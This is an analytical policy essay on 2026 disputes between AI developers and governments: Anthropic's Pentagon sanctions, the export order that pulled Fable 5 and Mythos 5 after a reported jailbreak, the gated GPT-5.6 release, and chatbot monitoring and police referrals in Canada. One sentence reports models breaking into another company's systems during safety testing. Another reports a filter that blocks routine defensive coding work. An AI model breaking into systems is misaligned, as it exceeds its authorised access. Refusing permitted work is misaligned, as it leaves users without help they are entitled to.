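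Some critics thought Anthropic was naive, either because of its ideals, as Hegseth's memorandum implied, or because it sold a general-purpose tool to an army and expected two clauses to govern its use. The first criticism fits the record poorly, since Anthropic had approved offensive cyber operations and did not object to the use of Claude in the Maduro raid. Its objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, which a developer knows more about than its customer. Amodei told Michael in January that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Department ran its operations.

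The second charge is more serious, because a clause that a company cannot enforce depends on the customer's good faith, and Anthropic would not have known about a breach. Still, contract terms can bind officials through their own lawyers and auditors, and a later leak or investigation could expose a violation. The Department spent three months trying to remove the two clauses, so it evidently did not consider them worthless. The sanctions also did not surprise Anthropic, because Hegseth had described most of them three days earlier.

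### What refusal cost and kept

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence.

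The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Lin's order in March suspended most of the measures within a month. The government argued that Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring proved the label had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because the revenue grew while her order protected the company. The D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the other designation, called the danger "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of defence contracts, including contractors' products, but Anthropic can still sell to other agencies, as MeriTalk reported in April.

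In return, Anthropic kept both clauses, and the Department never got Claude without them. White House officials still met Amodei in April to discuss Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA, part of the Department, had begun using it. It is hard to tell whether the dispute made officials more willing to issue the export order against two Anthropic models that June.

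The public benefit is less certain. The Department can turn to other suppliers for whatever their terms allow, so Anthropic's refusal prevents the two uses only where the Department would have used Claude. The refusal may also have pushed OpenAI to tighten its surveillance clause, since the dispute had made the subject front-page news.

In the notation of the first section, p was close to 1, because Hegseth announced the sanction in advance and carried it out. It is less clear whether accepting the terms would have prevented it. The government told Lin that it feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a company that accepted the clause would not have been sanctioned at that time, and it is better evidence than a lawyer's argument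 written months later.

### Compared with ending the contract

The Department could have ended its agreement and phased out Claude. The sanctions imposed instead were cruder, because they affected more people than that would have. The president's order applied to agencies with no military role, such as the housing finance regulator and the personnel office. Hegseth's post, read literally, would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban, but law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

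The president's order and the designations also gave Anthropic less notice and opportunity for review than debarment, the usual way to exclude a contractor. Anthropic learned of the order from social media, and it did not see the memorandum behind the designations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. An ordinary debarment would have let it answer the charges through an established procedure.

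The other two tests show less difference. The sanctions did not weaken Claude's security for anyone. A new Secretary could withdraw the designations, and a court has already set one aside. But customers who left may not return, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 will still apply after this dispute ends unless the Supreme Court or the full D.C. Circuit overturns it.

The government's best defence is that cancelling one agreement would not have removed Claude from the software that contractors sell to the military. The D.C. Circuit accepted this, saying Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every contractor's use. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with an excluded company. Even if the D.C. Circuit is right, the defence covers only the section 4713 designation, not the order to civilian agencies or the ban on commercial dealings.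 The threat to cut Anthropic off from every agency also came before anyone in the Department had written down a security reason for it.

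## United States control over the release of AI models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Three months earlier, the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The order concerned who else could use a model, and when. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide.

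### The voluntary order of 2 June

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to write classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model counts, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would get it early. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public might wait longer.

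Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In May, the White House scrapped a stricter draft that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Industry advocates who feared delays did much to shape the final version. On his first day back in office, Trump had rescinded a Biden order that required companies to give the government their safety test results.

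The framework was not due until 1 August, and the order did not define a covered frontier model (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company that released a model in June therefore had no procedure to follow. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major models before and after release.

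### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations to use in defending their own systems. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total looking for ways around those filters, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also notified the government of the release date several times, and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

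Two days after the launch, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the matter on a call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials.

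At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and violations could bring criminal penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as well as people such as a German engineer working in Chicago without permanent residence.

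Anthropic could not obey this rule without cutting off everybody. It already barred access from China, but a customer's location does not reveal citizenship. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and no time under the letter to build one. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for all users. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 until that evening.

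### Whether officials asked first

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down before they ordered anything. They disagree about how long the talks lasted, how much Anthropic knew, and what else it refused.

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), someone familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue".

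A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat" and provided no further details. A source close to the company also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach that day.

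Nearly all of these sources are anonymous and have a stake in the story, but some facts can be settled. The letter came more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, so the 90 minutes passed without a withdrawal and the government kept talking. In a public statement that evening, Anthropic denied that a "narrow potential jailbreak", a limited way around the safeguards, justified a recall. It almost certainly declined to withdraw the models, but it is unclear whether it also turned down a repair. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, House members asked the Commerce Department whether it had requested a voluntary pause and how much time it had allowed.

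Anthropic declined partly on principle. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new models, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody can get around. It also stood to lose hundreds of millions of users. But it supported giving the government the power to block dangerous models. Amodei had called for this only days earlier, and the company's statement repeated the call, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

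Officials had lost patience with Anthropic before Fable 5 was released publicly. That spring, the company gave them a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then added about 50 more, according to the *Washington Post*, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it then threatened export controls, but Anthropic's side says the company cut the firm off quickly when asked and needed no threat. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before the June launch. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, adds that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

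Amazon's report probably triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted, so a quick fix on the Friday afternoon is less likely to have been enough.

Whether the order was cruder than the request depends on whose account is right. If officials asked Anthropic to remove both models for everybody, the order was slightly narrower on paper, because Americans could have kept their access, but the same in practice. If they asked only for a repair, the order was much cruder, because it cut off every user of a working product. The order and the request gave about the same notice. But the order carried penalties, and it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they would need to study to repair the safeguards.

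### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment to stop particular sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

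Lawyers called the order novel for several reasons. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, and the department applied it to foreigners from all of them. The department had also never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. A Biden-era rule would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

The harder question is whether a person who types a request and reads the answer has received an export. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as an export, but in that case a copy of the program left the country. Someone using Fable 5 never receives the model. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such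 use under export controls, which suggests that members thought the department lacked the power to do so.

The government could answer that even remote use lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this argument by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code. Engineers can do that, with great effort, from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

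Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. Controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to ban all access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them, which the two sides disputed.

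On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The controls ended a week later, before a court could settle the dispute.

### The terms of 30 June

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred approved American companies and federal agencies, and to foreign nationals working for them or for Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

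*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, linked the decision to three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The letter reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

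Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's offer in more detail. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials will get earlier access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will also tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, assign staff to joint research, and give the government computing power for its tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with government testers, but the regular reports of misuse and the promised access to future models went further, as far as the public record shows.

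The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests then go to an older model. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work.

This loss probably did little to improve safety. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic has an interest in these findings, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had asked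 what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts did not share the alarm that led to the recall, at least by the end of the month.

The government had a stronger argument about the model itself, without its filters. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. An official who learns that outsiders have bypassed one filter cannot know in an afternoon whether the others will hold.

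### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready during the same weeks. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict it to approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked a company to hold back a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. It sent officials customers' names, and they responded.

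OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), explained the decision as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from users and from people defending computer systems. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

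| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| What it asked for | Withdrawal, or by some accounts a repair | A launch limited to approved partners |
| What the company did | Kept the models online and disputed the danger | Agreed, and said it disliked the process |
| Legal force | A licence requirement with penalties | None |
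| Duration | 18 days, with some access to Mythos 5 after 14 | 13 days |
| Conditions afterwards | Commitments covering future models | None made public |

This appears to favour complying early. OpenAI avoided a formal order, had a shorter wait and never had to withdraw a product from its users. It had accepted the restriction to get a general release within weeks, and it got one, so in this case officials did not make a temporary limit permanent. Altman, its chief executive, called the process "very productive".

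But the government asked the two companies for different things. Postponing a launch is much easier than recalling a model from hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done in Anthropic's place. Nobody had publicly reported a way around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI had no previous dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as "competitive with" an earlier version of Mythos, and Fortune judged it slightly behind Mythos 5.

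The cases are not independent either, because OpenAI made its choice two weeks after seeing Anthropic's models become unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said officials had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If that is right, OpenAI accepted a restriction under threat, and the threat was believable because of what had happened to Anthropic. A person familiar with the June order had predicted this to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House."

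Anthropic had also accommodated the government. It had let the government test its models for nearly two years, announced its release date, sought approval for its list of partners and dropped one of them on request. The order came anyway. In the notation of the first section, those steps are evidence about q, the chance of an imposed control after accommodation, while Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the models on 12 June is evidence about p. The evidence about q cannot be separated from the evidence about p, because the same company both accommodated the government and refused it within a month.

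For an hour or two that Friday, Anthropic had to choose between withdrawing access voluntarily and risking an order. Customers would have lost access either way. A voluntary withdrawal might have spared the company the penalties, the precedent and some of the later conditions, and a source close to the government's thinking said that pausing access would have prevented the order. But Anthropic would have accepted that officials can recall a product by telephone without giving a reason, and Legion LegalTech would have had no government order to challenge.

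The lesson other developers take from June may matter more than either company's losses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. A company that opened its model to official testers, and whose business partner reported a fault, lost the product for 18 days, when a less open company might have kept it.

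### The framework nobody can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the deadline. On 4 August the White House showed it to executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and said it would not publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the White House need not share a document widely merely because it is unclassified.

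The known details of the framework come from people who attended the meetings. It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. According to Axios, it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but officials told companies they were considering including them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The exemption is odd if the aim is to keep hacking ability from hostile governments, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

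Smaller developers were unhappy that the government kept its rules private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that a firm that has not seen the rules can't tell whether they will cover its next model, and may therefore decline to take part. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, found that the framework was still unpublished. It was unclear which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments.

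There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But publishing who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object would reveal nothing about the tests.

### De facto licensing

Under de facto licensing, developers need government approval to release a model although no law says so. Critics with very different politics think the United States now has such a system. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said there had been an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden rules. The libertarian Cato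 Institute (2026) called the secrecy contrary to the rule of law.

After the reports about GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed to the clause in the June order that disclaims licensing.

Other officials had described the process differently. One told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration first. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The process was licensing in the ordinary sense for the two companies it reached in June and July, because the government could enforce it with an export order and a cabinet secretary called the result approval. It is harder to say how well that description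 fits after August, because outsiders cannot read the rules. If a developer released a covered model over officials' objections and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence for the White House's account.

The administration argues that it had only existing tools to deal with a new danger. Officials say they turned to export controls as a last resort, after hours of asking. They told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new order, and thought Anthropic, which often warns about AI's dangers, had treated a warning about its own product lightly. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The case for some kind of check grew stronger that summer. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had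 broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

Critics mostly object to the government's method. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, blamed "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He called the Biden-era proposals flawed and overly complex, but at least predictable. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quotes a source who thinks an agreed scale of jailbreak severity might have prevented the June order. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes, and how easily others could find it.

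Funding is also a problem. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it would need $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's own AI plan. Without enough staff, CAISI depends on the companies it tests. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power is generous, but it means that the largest developers help to equip the office that judges them.

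The order had a downside abroad that American critics mention less. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, observed that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. European politicians renewed their calls for European models. If they succeed, American developers will lose customers, as American software firms in the 1990s feared they would lose customers to foreign encryption.

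### The accord and the bills

In the next step, again voluntary, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, which an executive order of the same day told agencies to use. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors up to a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

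Companies take on more under the accord than under the June order. In six months the government went from offering to test models before release, to reporting duties for one developer, to auditors at six. This looks only partly like a ratchet, because a ratchet depends on controls being cheap to extend, and outside auditors are a new expense that the earlier steps did not reduce. The summer's break-ins explain the accord at least as well. The possible extension to open-weight models would be a clearer example of a ratchet, since officials would be applying tests they had already built.

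Anthropic responded by circulating a draft bill in Congress. The June order would almost certainly have failed the draft's court test, because Amazon's report, as Anthropic describes it, concerned minor flaws that other models could find and did not point to damage or deaths on the scale the draft requires. The draft would have given Anthropic the hearing it lacked. But its harm threshold could stop officials from acting on a real danger while the evidence was incomplete, which is when a block before release is most useful. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

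Besides the Senate negotiators' September draft, there is a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service's analysts describe the basic choice for Congress as whether to keep relying on voluntary testing or require some models to be tested before release.

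The Remote Access Security Act, which received less attention in this debate, would let the Commerce Department regulate the remote use of controlled technology. This would supply much of the authority that lawyers found missing in June. If Congress passed it alongside a licensing law with court review, officials could still choose to send a letter that takes effect the same evening instead of using the licensing procedure, in which they must prove their case. Any bill meant to prevent a repeat of the events of 12 June would therefore also have to limit the use of export controls on AI models.

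## Monitoring AI users and reporting them to the police

The American orders of June 2026 concerned who could use a model. Governments also want to know what people do with it, and developers rarely need to build new access to find out. A model has to receive a message in readable form before it can answer, so most chatbot companies can read their customers' conversations. The companies already inspect these conversations to enforce their own rules, and officials want them to report more of what they find.

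### From the filter to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Automated systems check what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, trained to sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless, and others match files against fingerprints of known illegal ones. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who rate the risk against set criteria and ask mental health experts about difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

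Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. A person may first learn of a referral when an officer comes to their door.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy, and pointed them to helplines instead, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. It reports child abuse images to the American clearinghouse for such material, and sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Google's and Anthropic's general terms also let them disclose user data to prevent serious harm.

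### Why most flags are wrong

Very few people are planning an attack, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless users. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 90 percent of dangerous users but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Among ten million users, 100 are dangerous and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless users, so only about 1 in 112 flags is right.

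A company criticised for missing an attacker will be tempted to loosen the filter. Suppose the looser version catches 95 percent of dangerous users but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

| Per ten million users | First filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users caught, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1 in 112 | 1 in 1,054 |

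The looser filter finds five more dangerous people and flags 90,000 more harmless ones.

Human review helps a great deal. If staff review the cases flagged by the first filter, dismissing 99 percent of the harmless ones and keeping 90 percent of the dangerous ones, they pass on 81 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones. More than half of the police visits would still go to harmless people, and 19 dangerous people would go unreported. These rates are invented, and real reviewers may do better or worse. But they have to tell a planned attack from a crime novel or an outburst of anger, often from text alone.

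### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a teenager shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June.

OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", and staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company decided against it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted it only after the killings, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

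The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Israel National News, reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some employees urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided that the posts did not show an imminent risk of serious harm.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the same reason in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, writing that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had written that test itself, and its published policy at the time was that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others (CP24, 2026).

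The attack came eight months later, so the reviewers were right that it was not imminent in the ordinary sense. The test was probably at fault, because it was based on timing when the evidence was mostly about intent.

Lawsuits filed later allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the company's written threshold for alerting the police mattered less than who was allowed to apply it.

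The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered a second account after the police released her name. When a company closes an account without telling anyone, it can no longer monitor the user, who is free to start again elsewhere.

### The ultimatum and the letter

Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February, and three other ministers attended. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said afterwards that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", according to The Logic. Global News' *Minister 'disappointed' in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* reported that the ministers wanted to change the threshold for telling the police.

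They made this demand without knowing the details of the case. When reporters raised this, Fraser said the government needed to learn "what conversations are taking place that law enforcement is currently blind to", according to Lethbridge News Now. Giving police that view would expose far more than one banned account.

In O'Leary's letter, sent two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It had also made its criteria for referral more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the June account under the new criteria.

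She said OpenAI had begun revising the criteria "several months ago", before the shooting became a political issue. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, applying them to accounts already closed for violence would have produced a referral in time for police to look into it. That might not have prevented the killings, since a referral only gives officers something to investigate.

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge", Global News reported. Solomon said he would also meet other AI companies to secure a "consistent and clear approach to escalation" (Osman, 2026, *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols*). In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

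### The bill that followed

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, less than four months after the ultimatum. Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large social networks and chatbots. For the police question, four of its provisions matter:

- The commission must issue guidelines on when a service "should notify" the RCMP of content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously injure another person.
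- Chatbot companies must disclose their criteria for telling the police, "if any", and how many times they did so.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm anyone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
- Nothing in the law requires a company to search proactively for harmful content.

This is milder than the ministers' threat. The bill contains no outright duty to report, and a company with no referral process could apparently comply by saying so. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that the province had wanted more.

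The threshold has fallen all the same:

| Date | Who set it | When the police should hear |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Imminent threat of serious physical harm (referral optional) |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user gives no target, means or timing |
| June 2026 | Bill C-34's guidelines, if it passes | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury |

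The last test does not mention imminence, and "reasonable grounds to suspect" is a low standard. In the worked example, the test would move a provider towards the looser filter.

The promise that companies need not search is also weaker than it looks, because a chatbot cannot break off when a user expresses an intention to kill unless something checks every message for this. The model could do the checking without any employee reading the conversation, which matters for privacy. The bill also exempts private messages on social networks from its duties but has no such exemption for chatbots, so it would cover what a Canadian confides to a regulated chatbot but not the same message sent privately to a friend on a social network.

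The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the crisis provision could expose conversations to the police, because the RCMP might count as a crisis service. This seems unlikely, since the bill's wording has the chatbot direct the user to the service, not pass on the conversation. The penalty for breaking the law is a stronger worry. It can reach $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater (DLA Piper, 2026), and companies facing fines of that size may treat the guidelines as rules.

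As of 5 December 2026 the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year. The government has a majority, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the culture minister cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill. But debate has mostly been about its ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hatred. Geist (2026) complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. It leaves the police threshold to the commission, which could lower it further without a vote in Parliament.

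OpenAI's quick concessions may have persuaded ministers that guidelines would be enough. Nobody outside the government can be sure, because an earlier online harms bill, introduced in 2024, had failed to pass, and ministers wanted a law on social media whatever OpenAI did. In the terms of the first section, q was high from the start, and any benefit from accommodating the government came through a lower D, the burden of the law that followed.

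### Liability and the growth of reporting

Accommodation did not protect OpenAI from being sued. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and Altman in California. They argue that it had a duty to warn the police, a duty no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

A ruling for the province could change monitoring more than Bill C-34 would. If a company owes damages for each attacker it fails to report and almost nothing for each harmless user it reports, it will report more people. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said any reporting law should be narrow enough to protect users' privacy. A court in a negligence case has less room to set such limits in advance.

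OpenAI already refers many cases to the police. On 30 October it disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, without giving a breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that there is no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI will begin publishing regular reports in early 2027. It has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals is about one per million or fewer, which is nowhere near everyone its filters flag. It would be useful to know how many referrals led police to a real threat and how many did not, but only the police can supply those numbers.

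The same announcement extended the monitoring to new purposes. ChatGPT will give all users, including historians and journalists, less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It may end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. Each control seems to make the next easier to add, since a system that can detect violent talk can also restrict it at little extra expense. But these changes all came from OpenAI, and no government is known to have demanded them.

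Requests from governments are growing too:

| Requests received by OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than conversations | 224 | 620 |
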